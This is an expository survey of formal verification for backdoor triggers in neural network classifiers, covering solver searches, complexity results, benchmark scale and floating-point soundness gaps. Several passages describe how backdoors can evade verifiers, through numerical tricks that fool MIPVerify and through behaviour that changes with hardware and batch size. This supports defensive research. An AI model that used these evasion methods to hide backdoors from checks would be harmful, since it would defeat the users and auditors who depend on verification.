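| Success rate to rule out | Batch size | Share of batches to exceed | 3 layers of 10 ReLUs | 5 layers of 50 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
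| 0.9 | 5 | 41% | 32 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 47 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 0.8 | 5 | 67% | 56 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 0.8 | 10 | 89% | 69 minutes | 10 hours (the limit) |

In the easiest setting, the solver ruled out triggers for all ten labels in three of the six networks and for nine labels in a fourth. It reached the ten-hour limit in every setting on a network with five layers of 50 units that used the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. A cautious user would want to rule out triggers that work on 80% of images, or even 50%, since an attacker may be content with that. For a 50% success rate and batches of five, the solver would have to prove about 97% of batches free of triggers, so it could answer "unknown" for only about 3%.

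Pham and Sun also tested whether their method could find planted triggers. They trained 45 new networks, stamping a white 3-by-3 square on 20% of the training images. The method recovered exactly that square in 33 of the networks, taking 50 seconds on average. In the other 12, the poisoning had failed. Either the network gave every image the target label, which left nothing to test, or the square worked on less than 80% of the images, so Pham and Sun did not start the search.

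They made the search easier, though, by first removing every test image on which the planted square did not work, which guaranteed that some patch would work on all the remaining images. A user who doesn't know the trigger cannot filter images this way. In an unfiltered sample of 90 images, a trigger with an 80% success rate would fail on about 18, so a search for a patch that works on all 90 would not return it. The sequential test allows for such failures, but Pham and Sun ran it only on cleanly trained networks, so only the statistical argument supports its protection against passing a poisoned network as clean.

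### Triggers in networks that nobody poisoned

A solver can return a working trigger that nobody planted. Both studies found such triggers in networks trained on clean data. Sun and colleagues trained clean versions of their four digit-recognition networks and ran VPN again. A single patch sent 57.3% of images to the label 2 in one of the fully connected networks and 68.2% in the other. These rates probably include images that really show a 2, since the paper compares them with the share of such images, about a tenth. Pham and Sun found two triggers, for the labels 2 and 5, in a small tanh network, each with a success rate of at least 80%.

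Pham and Sun suggest that these triggers are related to universal adversarial perturbations, single alterations that each fool a network on most images. *BackWeak* (2025) credits Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with the first demonstration, and defines a perturbation $v$ as universal if

$$\Pr_{x}\big[k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{with}\quad \|v\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $k(x)$ is the label that the network gives to $x$, and $\delta$ is the share of images that $v$ may miss. If we require one particular wrong label and replace the limit on the size of $v$ with a limit on which pixels may change, we get the definition of a fixed trigger.

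Zeng and colleagues treat universal perturbations and backdoors as one class of perturbation with different origins. An attacker computes a universal perturbation to fool a finished network, but chooses a backdoor pattern first and then trains the network to respond to it. A solver checks only what the finished network computes, so it cannot tell the two apart, and a user who suspects sabotage needs other evidence.

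The success rate of the patch a solver finds doesn't reliably show whether a network has a backdoor. The planted triggers worked on at least 98.9% of images and the accidental ones on far fewer, but the solver doesn't necessarily return the planted trigger. The patch that nnenum found in a poisoned traffic-sign network worked on just over 30% of images, a smaller share than the accidental patch in the clean digit networks. A 50% threshold would have misclassified both the poisoned network and the clean ones.

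Transfer between networks may also help distinguish planted triggers from accidental ones. The patches from the poisoned fully connected networks also worked on the convolutional networks trained on the same data, but the accidental patches did not work on the clean convolutional networks. Sun and colleagues suggest that accidental triggers depend more on the structure of a particular network. That is plausible, but they had only four clean networks, and *BackWeak* notes that universal perturbations computed for one network often work on networks with a different architecture.

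An outsider with access to the weights could find an accidental trigger the same way Sun and colleagues did, so a user deciding whether to deploy the network should worry about a trigger even if nobody planted it.

A counterexample from a local check is even weaker evidence of a backdoor. Childress and colleagues describe formal verification for backdoors as a search for an input very close to a clean one that activates the hidden rule, and they treat that input as revealing the trigger. But honestly trained networks also often fail local robustness checks, so the input may just be an adversarial example.

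Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a network proved robust to small changes is also safe from any backdoor whose trigger is such a change. They add that this does not cover many backdoors, including those with semantic triggers, and that some small changes should alter the label. For example, a horizontal line at the top of a 1 can make it a 7. This last objection is weaker for a query about fixed triggers, because a line that properly turns a 1 into a 7 does not turn a 0 or an 8 into a 7.

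### Several triggers for one backdoor

VPN found digit patches in other positions, which shows that a planted backdoor can respond to patterns the attacker never chose. This matters for repair, which usually means recovering a trigger, retraining the network on stamped images with their correct labels, and checking that the trigger no longer works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* examines what is left after such repairs.

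The researchers compared the values inside a backdoored network on clean and triggered images, and took the average difference as the "backdoor direction". For each image, they then searched for a perturbation that raises the target label's score and moves the internal values in that direction. They tested two published repair methods on networks that sort small color photographs into ten classes. After repair, the original trigger succeeded on 7% to 21% of images, close to the 10% expected by chance, but the new perturbations succeeded on 63% to 87%.

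Some of that success may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The search could change each pixel by up to 32/255, about an eighth of its range, which is a large allowance. Before any repair, an ordinary adversarial attack with the same allowance and no knowledge of the backdoor direction succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on one type of network, compared with 92% to 100% for the guided search. The paper acknowledges that a high success rate alone does not show that a perturbation uses the backdoor. Its better evidence comes from an experiment that shifted the network's internal values for clean images along the backdoor direction, without changing any pixels. This raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%, though the network had not yet been repaired.

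These alternative triggers are also input-specific, so a query about fixed patches would not cover them. The researchers leave the search for universal triggers to future work. For the triggers it does cover, an exact query has an advantage over trigger inversion. Recovering one trigger and training it away shows only that this pattern has stopped working, while a proof that no patch of a given size works would cover the planted trigger and every alternative of that size. The proof would have to apply to the repaired weights, so the solver should be run after the repair.

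### Counting the inputs on which a trigger works

Some work predates both studies and approaches triggers from another side. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, asked how many inputs have a property, where other verifiers asked only whether one exists. For a known trigger $t$ on a set $M$ of pixels, they count the inputs $x$ that satisfy

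$$x_j = t_j \text{ for all } j \in M \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) = y.$$

Dividing the number of inputs on which the trigger works by the number of all inputs that carry it gives the trigger's success rate over every possible image, whereas testing gives the rate only on a sample.

The tool NPAQ handles binarized networks, in which every weight is $+1$ or $-1$ and every neuron outputs one of two values. Such a network can be written as a formula over true-or-false variables. Counting the formula's solutions exactly is too hard in general, so NPAQ estimates the number. It splits the solutions at random into many small groups of roughly equal size, has a solver list the solutions in one group, and multiplies that group's count by the number of groups. With the default settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability.

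The digit images had 100 black-or-white pixels, and fixing the trigger left $2^{96}$ possible inputs, too many to list. The 1,056 counting problems covered robustness and fairness as well as triggers, on networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. NPAQ finished 97.1% of them within 24 hours each. Baluta and colleagues found that a trigger's success rate on test images can differ considerably from its rate over all inputs.

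This is a reason for caution about relying on test images, but the count gives every possible image equal weight, and nearly all of the $2^{96}$ are random static. A trigger could fail on most static and still work on every digit a person would write. The user also has to give NPAQ the trigger in advance, so it can measure a known backdoor but cannot show that there is none.

### Shared perturbations since 2022

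The closest successors to the 2022 studies verify networks against universal perturbations. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of images that provably keep their correct label under the worst single perturbation that changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The simplest approach treats each image separately, as if the attacker could choose a new perturbation for each. Zeng and colleagues improved on this by requiring all the images to share one perturbation. For an ordinarily trained digit network and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this raised certified accuracy from 52% to 63%. For a larger digit network, certified accuracy was zero with either method.

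The method was then tried on two poisoned digit networks. One had a faint trigger that changed pixels by at most 5/255. Its certified accuracy fell sharply before $\varepsilon$ reached 5/255, while a clean network's did not, so the method gave a usable warning. The other trigger was a full-contrast patch like the one in BadNets, and the poisoned network's results looked no different from the clean one's. A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, but the property allows every pixel to change by up to $\varepsilon$. An $\varepsilon$ large enough to include the patch therefore lets the attacker replace the entire image, and no network keeps its labels under that much change.

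Zeng and colleagues found an indirect way to expose patches. When they trained new networks on the poisoned data with a method meant to resist adversarial examples, the target label had an unusually high certified accuracy. Like transfer from a small network, this helps only users who have the training data. *CBD* (2023) uses statistics instead of solvers. It guarantees detection of a backdoor when the trigger's size and its robustness to random noise added to the input together satisfy a certain inequality.

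The next advance was to combine shared perturbations with branch-and-bound. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, start from a way to prove that no single perturbation breaks a whole group of images. Let $m_i(\delta)$ be the margin by which image $i$ keeps its correct label under the perturbation $\delta$, and suppose that bound propagation gives $m_i(\delta) \ge L_i \cdot \delta + a_i$. If every margin were negative, any weighted average of them would be negative too. So it is enough to find weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

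$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,(L_i \cdot \delta + a_i) \;=\; -\varepsilon\,\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i L_i\Big\|_1 + \sum_i \lambda_i a_i \;\ge\; 0.$$

For example, suppose $\delta$ is a single number between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and the bounds for two images are $\delta + 0.02$ and $-\delta + 0.02$. Each bound can drop to $-0.08$, so neither image is provably safe by itself. But the two bounds always average 0.02, so no $\delta$ makes both margins negative.

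When the bounds are too loose for this to work, Suresh and colleagues split ReLUs into their two cases and repeat the calculation on each part. Splitting all the copies of the network together quickly produces too many subproblems. With a limit of 1,000 subproblems and three images, joint splitting gives each image only about 10 cases, while splitting each image separately would give it 333. Their tool, RABBit, does some of both and combines the results in a mixed-integer program. They tested it on sets of 50 images, allowing 50 minutes per set. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for four of their nine networks, counting only images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. The first results column shows α,β-CROWN, which splits but treats images separately, and the second shows the earlier method of Banerjee and Singh, which links the images but does not split.

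| Network and $\varepsilon$ | Splitting only | Linked images only | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ordinary training, 1/255 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| Photographs, robust training, 5/255 | 53.8 | 51.6 | 59.8 |
| Photographs, larger network, robust training, 2/255 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| Digits, ordinary training, 0.07 | 83.6 | 60.6 | 84.8 |

Splitting helped more than linking the images, and doing both helped most. Over all nine networks, RABBit beat the best earlier tool by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points. These average gains are modest, but they don't capture cases like the second two-pixel network in the previous section, which a tool that treats images separately can never settle, however much it splits.

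Training can make the proofs easier. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* presents CITRUS, a method for training networks to be provably robust to universal perturbations. When Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on photographs, it certified 83.6% of images for a network trained this way at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, compared with 65.4% for the ordinarily trained network at half that $\varepsilon$. A developer can use this method to offer evidence about a network, but it doesn't help a user who has to judge one that somebody else trained.

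RABBit is sound but not complete, and Suresh and colleagues evaluated it on faint perturbations of the whole image, not on patches. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool, SABRE, which splits on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs instead of on the neuron itself. It solved more of the 817 test problems than earlier methods did. But those problems concerned global robustness, which requires any two similar inputs to produce similar outputs, and SABRE is also incomplete. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues describe verification across several runs of a network as much less explored than local robustness. The exact question about fixed triggers is also harder in principle. Wurm proves that this question, which has an "exists" followed by a "for all", belongs to a class of problems thought to be too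 hard for a single solver query of the usual kind.

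## How hard is it to rule out every trigger?

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by the quantifiers needed to state them. Asking whether a trigger exists requires one more quantifier than asking whether a network is locally robust.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a network has an adversarial example near a given image is in NP because the question has the form "there exists an $x'$", and $x'$ itself is the certificate. Deciding whether the image is robust has the form "for all $x'$" and is in co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short certificate.

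Wurm's earlier paper, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), proves that certifying the local robustness of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This means that the problem is in co-NP and that every other problem in co-NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for certifying local robustness would therefore imply P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

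The claim that a fixed trigger exists has the form "there exists a $t$ such that for all $x$". Someone can write down a proposed trigger, but nobody can check that it works just by running the network, because it must work on every image. That check is a co-NP problem. Problems of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and co-NP are the first level, and each further alternation of "exists" and "for all" adds another. Most researchers believe that the levels are all different, but nobody has proved it.

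### A network that counts clauses

Wurm proves that deciding whether a fixed trigger exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete when the patch pixels take values from a finite set and the trigger has to work on all inputs that satisfy given linear constraints. Membership in $\Sigma_2^P$ is easier to prove than hardness. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess the patch, which is short to write down because its values come from a finite set. Checking that the network then assigns the target label to every allowed input $x$ is in co-NP.

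To prove hardness, Wurm starts from a logic problem already known to be $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. The input is a formula $\varphi$ made of $m$ clauses joined by "and", where each clause is an "or" of three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). The variables are divided into two groups, $u$ and $v$. The problem is to decide whether some setting of $u$ makes $\varphi$ false for every setting of $v$.

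The proof turns $\varphi$ into a network. Each variable becomes a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The $u$ variables are the patch, and the $v$ variables are the rest of the image. Write $\text{clamp}(s) = \max(0,s) - \max(0,s-1)$, which cuts $s$ off below 0 and above 1. For a pixel with value $z_a$, the network computes one number for the literal $a$ and one for its negation:

$$\alpha_a = \text{clamp}(2z_a - 1), \qquad \alpha_{\neg a} = \text{clamp}(1 - 2z_a).$$

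On a black or white pixel, one of these is 1 and the other is 0. For each clause, the network adds up its three literals and caps the sum at 1, so the result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The total over all clauses, $M$, is the number of satisfied clauses. Gray pixels cannot raise $M$ above what black and white pixels can reach, because rounding every pixel to black or white never lowers $M$.

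The network has two labels, one with the score $M$ and the target label with the constant score $m - \tfrac12$, so it predicts the target exactly when $M < m - \tfrac12$. If a patch makes $\varphi$ unsatisfiable, then $M$ is at most $m-1$ on every image, and the patch is a trigger. If $\varphi$ can still be satisfied, the satisfying values of $v$ give an image on which $M = m$, and the network predicts the other label. So the network has a trigger exactly when some setting of $u$ makes $\varphi$ unsatisfiable. With $n$ variables, the construction needs only $4n + 2m + 1$ nodes besides the inputs.

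One example is $\varphi = (u \lor v) \land (u \lor \neg v)$, which has only two literals per clause for brevity. If the patch pixel $u$ is black, the clauses reduce to $v$ and $\neg v$, which cannot both be true. $M$ is then at most 1, below the target's score of 1.5, so black is a trigger. If $u$ is white, both clauses are true for every image, so the target always loses.

The proof uses patches of pure black and white, but it extends to the 256 levels of an image file if the slope of 2 in the two literal formulas is changed to 510. Every level $k/255$ then produces exactly 0 or 1, and the rest of the argument is the same.

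### What the theorem rules out

A robustness verifier solves co-NP problems. Suppose that a scanner could decide every trigger problem by making polynomially many calls to such a verifier, choosing each call based on earlier answers and doing a polynomial amount of work between calls. A $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem would then be in $P^{NP}$, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that class. Wurm concludes that no such scanner can be complete unless the hierarchy collapses in this way.

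The loop used earlier on the two-pixel network alternates between finding a patch and finding an image on which that patch fails. If the pixel values come from a finite set, the loop always ends, because each round eliminates at least one patch. But unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, there are networks on which the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial.

The theorem does not rule out scanners that make exponentially many calls, scanners that are fast on most networks, or scanners that sometimes answer "unknown". It applies only when patches can grow with the network. A patch of nine gray pixels can be filled in a huge number of ways, but that number stays fixed as the network grows, so in theory a scanner could run one robustness query for each. The problem is then back in co-NP, though nobody could run that many queries.

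The earlier paper *Attack of the Tails* (2020) defines backdoor detection as deciding whether a network differs from a given reference network on any input, and proves this NP-hard by a translation from logic formulas. This problem is simpler because it has a single "exists" (there exists an input on which the two networks differ). It is also less useful to someone who has downloaded a network, since they rarely have a clean copy to compare it with, and two honestly trained networks would differ on many inputs anyway.

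### A list of images instead of all inputs

If the trigger only has to work on an explicit list of images $x_1, \dots, x_K$, the problem drops to NP. Wurm does not treat this case, but the derivation is short. The certificate is the patch $t$, which can be checked by running the network on the $K$ stamped images and seeing whether each gets the target label. This takes time proportional to $K$ times the size of the network. If pixel values are continuous, the certificate can instead specify which linear piece each ReLU uses in each of the $K$ copies of the network. Linear programming can then find a suitable $t$ or show that those choices allow none. Either way, the existence of a trigger is in NP and its absence is in co-NP, like local robustness. The problem stays in NP if the trigger is allowed to miss some images, because the checker can count the misses.

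The problem is still NP-complete. When the list holds one image and the patch covers that whole image, the problem is to decide whether any input gets the target label. With the two labels swapped in the clause-counting network, such an input exists exactly when $\varphi$ can be satisfied.

The extra level of difficulty therefore comes from covering inputs that nobody has listed. Listing them all is impractical, because with 100 image pixels the clause-counting network has $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images, about $10^{30}$, and a bound that is polynomial in the length of that list is of no practical use. The studies in the previous section worked with samples, which kept their solver queries on the first level.

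### Gray patches

With continuous patch values the problem is still in $\Sigma_2^P$, but the hardness proof no longer works. The formula $\varphi = (u \lor v) \land (\neg u \lor \neg v)$ is a counterexample. A white $v$ satisfies both clauses when $u$ is black, and a black $v$ does when $u$ is white, so neither value of $u$ is a trigger. But at $u = 0.5$ the literals $u$ and $\neg u$ both have the value 0, so the clauses reduce to $v$ and $\neg v$, and the network predicts the target class on every image. Gray is therefore a trigger, even though $\varphi$ is satisfiable for both truth values of $u$, the only values the original logic problem allows.

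It is not known whether the continuous problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Wurm claims only that this proof cannot show it to be as hard, not that it is easier. An easier continuous problem would benefit users, since solvers already treat pixels as continuous.

Wurm suggests that such values explain the "triggers" that gradient searches find but nobody planted. This is plausible when a real patch can take only a few values, as with a black-and-white sticker, but less convincing for ordinary images. In the example, every $u$ strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 is a trigger. That range includes 128 of the 256 levels in an image file, so the search would have found something an attacker could use. Accidental triggers, like those solvers found in clean networks, are a simpler explanation, and Wurm does not test the idea on trained networks.

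### Are the hard cases freaks?

These theorems are all about the worst case, and a network built to encode a logic puzzle has little in common with one trained on photographs. The hard cases may depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a little noise would destroy. Smoothed analysis can test this. An adversary chooses the worst network, random noise then shifts every weight, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Smoothed analysis explained why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite being very slow in the worst case.

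Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that exact verification can remain hard after Gaussian noise is added to a network's parameters. The noise has a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, and the original weights lie between $-1$ and 1. Unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network, even when the networks have only one hidden layer.

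The proof again uses a network that counts clauses, but it starts from formulas of two kinds. Either some assignment satisfies all $m$ clauses, or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard. The network's maximum output is $m/3$ for the first kind and at most $0.3m$ for the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of $m/60$, or about $0.0167m$, on each side. At any point in the input region, the noise moves the output by at most about $0.009m$ on average. The margin and this bound both grow in proportion to $m$, so the margin remains larger in large networks, and the chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$.

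Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, but a user worried about backdoors has reason to care about the worst case, because the supplier may have wanted the network to be hard to verify. A supplier could do this with a tool like ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable ReLUs, forcing a solver to split more often. The 2026 verification competition included 120 problems that mixed original and rewritten networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools solved all 120, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94 and Bright solved 82.

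Worst-case theorems also do not establish the size at which a problem becomes impractical to solve. The same competition included 100 networks that encode logic formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four tools solved every one within the limit of about 100 seconds per network.

### How large a network can solvers handle?

The competition's rules limit how much anyone can conclude about scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time limits within a benchmark (a set of related problems) could total at most six hours, and that tools ran on one rented machine with at most 24 GB of graphics memory. The 2026 rules were the same. In both years the networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The table shows what α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, solved on seven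 of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
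| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| Photographs, robustly trained | Not given | 3,072 or more | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem on VGG-16, the largest network, but only just over 60% of the problems on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. On the traffic-sign networks, all 36 of the winner's solutions were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

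The number of ReLUs that stay undecided over the region being checked matters more. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but robustness over a large input domain only for networks with a few dozen nodes, because the larger domain left more ReLUs to split. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covered the whole input space, using networks that certify the safety of control systems. Three tools solved all 12 of its problems, but those networks had between two and six inputs, and even a small digit image has 784. A patch query over a sample falls between local robustness and a check of the whole input space, because only a few pixels are free, but each can take any value from black to white.

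Solvers can do better on average problems than the shares in the table suggest, because the benchmarks for photographs with 100 and 200 classes exclude images that bound propagation could prove without splitting. Longer time limits would still leave some problems unsolved. On the robustly trained networks, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems and left 2,994 unsolved, including 14% of the problems for one network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also notes that hard properties often can't be verified within a reasonable computing budget.

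Neither competition had a benchmark on backdoor triggers, so these results show how solvers perform on simpler questions than whether a network has such a trigger.

### Positions, labels and copies

If the query for each patch position and target label took the 100 seconds that many competition problems allow, a search for 3-by-3 patches on one machine would take this long:

| Image | Labels | Positions | Queries | Time |
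|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 pixels | 10 | 676 | 6,760 | 8 days |
| 32 by 32 pixels | 43 | 900 | 38,700 | 45 days |
| 224 by 224 pixels | 1,000 | 49,284 | 49 million | 156 years |

These queries are independent, so a user who can afford many machines can run them in parallel. A thousand machines would finish the last search in about 57 days.

Extra copies of the network are a worse problem than extra queries because they make each query harder. If 20 ReLUs are undecided in each copy, one copy has at most $2^{20}$ combinations of cases, about a million, and five copies have at most $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$. Many of those combinations are impossible because the copies share the patch pixels, but the solver has to do some work to rule them out. Adding machines does little to offset this exponential growth.

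Sampling multiplies the running time again, because Pham and Sun's test has to rule out a trigger at each of the 676 positions for each of at least 95 batches. Their time on the smallest network averages about 0.03 seconds per position. If each position took 100 seconds instead, the test would take at least 74 days per label.

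## Does a proof about the network hold for the deployed program?

If a solver finishes and reports that no trigger exists, its proof is about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network is a program that rounds the result of almost every operation, using particular software on particular hardware, so it may behave differently even if the proof is correct. The solver also rounds its own calculations, so it may be wrong even about the real-number network.

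### Why the order of addition matters

Most programs store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. Double precision keeps 53 of them. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{53}$, but just above that only the even ones, so a machine that rounds down stores $2^{53}+1$ as $2^{53}$. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give this example of what follows:

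$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

In real arithmetic both sums equal 1. Single precision keeps only 24 binary digits, so the same thing happens there at $2^{24}$, about 17 million.

Every neuron adds up many products, but the mathematical description of a network does not specify the order. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways. The software library determines the order, which can depend on the hardware, the available memory and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). The order can also vary between runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025) traces such variation to parallel summation, software that merges several operations into one, and changes in scheduling.

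### When the solver is wrong about the mathematics

MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, is exact in theory, but it solves its equations with a general-purpose optimizer that works in floating point. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed small networks that were certain to have a counterexample and ran MIPVerify on them. They tried 8,500 settings with each of three optimizers, and MIPVerify reported every time that no counterexample existed.

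They then used such a network to add a backdoor to a digit classifier. The backdoor activated when the top left pixel, which is black in every image of the dataset, was slightly brighter than black. The classifier with the backdoor passed verification exactly as the original did. Since the real-number network contained the backdoor, a solver that calculated correctly would have found it.

As a defense, Zombori and colleagues suggest adding a very small perturbation to the weights before verification. Ordinary trained networks tolerate this well, so it should reduce accuracy only slightly. The proof then applies only to the perturbed weights, so the user has to deploy those. They propose the defense only against their own attack and expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

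A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which ensures that the interval contains the exact value. However, Szász and colleagues report that the bounding code in the version of α,β-CROWN they tested ignored numerical errors.

Ordinary programming mistakes can also produce false proofs, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. At the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers. No other tool could find a counterexample to any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. To catch such cases, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 26 small networks with 206 known counterexamples, so any claimed proof for one of these problems must be false. The benchmark includes only counterexamples that strong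 gradient attacks failed to find, so that a verifier can't settle the problem with a quick search and has to attempt a proof.

α,β-CROWN claimed 10 such proofs when it split on ReLUs, and the 2023 version of Marabou claimed 29. The α,β-CROWN errors came from a library that computes its bounds. The library assumed that two settings of an averaging layer were always equal, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they were not. NeuralSAT, another verifier, used the same library and made the same mistake, so comparing the two tools would not have exposed it. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. None of the tools claimed a false proof on the benchmark's plain ReLU networks without averaging layers, the kind closest to those in the trigger studies.

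The verification competition has since adopted a version of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could have avoided errors by never claiming a proof. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and five tools each reported 14 proofs. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. The one for α,β-CROWN and eight of those for NeuralSAT came from this benchmark. A benchmark like this can reveal bugs, but a verifier that passes it may still have others.

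### Proofs that someone else can check

The most direct remedy would be to verify the verifier, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature tool, which is large and complicated software. The alternative is to have the solver write out a certificate that a much simpler program can check. In the usual form, described in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the certificate is a tree that repeats the solver's case splits, with a list of numbers at the end of each branch showing that the case is impossible.

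Those numbers come from a result in linear algebra called the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear constraints $Ax \le b$ has no solution, then there are multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

$$\lambda^{\top} A = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda^{\top} b < 0.$$

Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives "$0 \le$ a negative number", which is a contradiction. For example, the toy network from earlier outputs $|x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the claim to prove is that its output stays below 1.5. On the right half the output is $x$, so a counterexample would need $x \le 1$ and $-x \le -1.5$. Adding the two gives $0 \le -0.5$. On the left half the output is $-x$, so a counterexample would need $-x \le 1$ and $x \le -1.5$, and adding them gives the same contradiction. The certificate consists of one split at zero and the multipliers $(1, 1)$ for each half. The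 checker has to confirm that the arithmetic is correct and that the two halves cover the whole range.

Checking one list of multipliers is fast. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions and checking them in exact arithmetic, so that nobody has to trust the solver. MIPVerify could not have produced a valid certificate for the networks it wrongly verified, because none exists for a false claim.

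The size of the whole certificate is more of a problem, since a proof with a million cases needs a million lists. Exact arithmetic is also slow. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that Marabou's built-in checker itself uses floating point, which brings back a smaller version of the original problem. Researchers have built a checker that is formally proven correct, but most verifiers do not yet produce certificates for it to check.

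### A correct proof about a network nobody runs

A perfect certificate would still be about the real-number network. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-number network, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Let $r(x)$ be the set of all results that the program might return for the input $x$, with each result written as the margins by which the correct label beats the others. For local robustness, a practically sound verifier has to show that

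$$\forall x \in D \;\; \forall z \in r(x): \quad z \ge 0,$$

where $D$ is the set of allowed inputs. The second "for all" is there because the same input can give different results when the order of addition changes.

They prove that the standard bounding methods do not guarantee this, even when the methods round outward correctly. The sums above show why. If a verifier evaluates $(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1$ with intervals, every step is exact, so its interval contains only the number 1. A program that adds the same three numbers in the other order returns 0, which is outside the interval, so the bound does not hold for the program even though the verifier computed it correctly.

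An attacker can turn this gap into a backdoor that depends on the machine instead of the input. Szász and colleagues made five altered versions of a digit classifier, each designed to give wrong labels in some computing environments and to work normally in others. This table gives the test accuracy of one of them, run with two software libraries:

| Library and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
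|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics card | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics card | 0.11% | 98.11% |

On the same graphics card, processing ten images together instead of one changed a network from almost always wrong to almost always right. The researchers tested eight verification methods in ten configurations. All of them detected that this network was unsafe, but every configuration missed at least two of the other backdoors. MIPVerify, running in double precision, certified 97 of 100 images as robust for a network that classified only 0.11% of test images correctly in single precision. DeepPoly, the bounding method behind Pham and Sun's proofs about triggers, also failed, although its developers designed it to be sound for floating-point arithmetic.

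A query about patches would not detect this kind of backdoor, because the behavior does not depend on the image. An attacker could also make the network misbehave only when a certain pattern appears in the input and the program runs in a certain environment. A solver that analyzes the real-number network could then correctly report that no patch works, even though the deployed network has a trigger.

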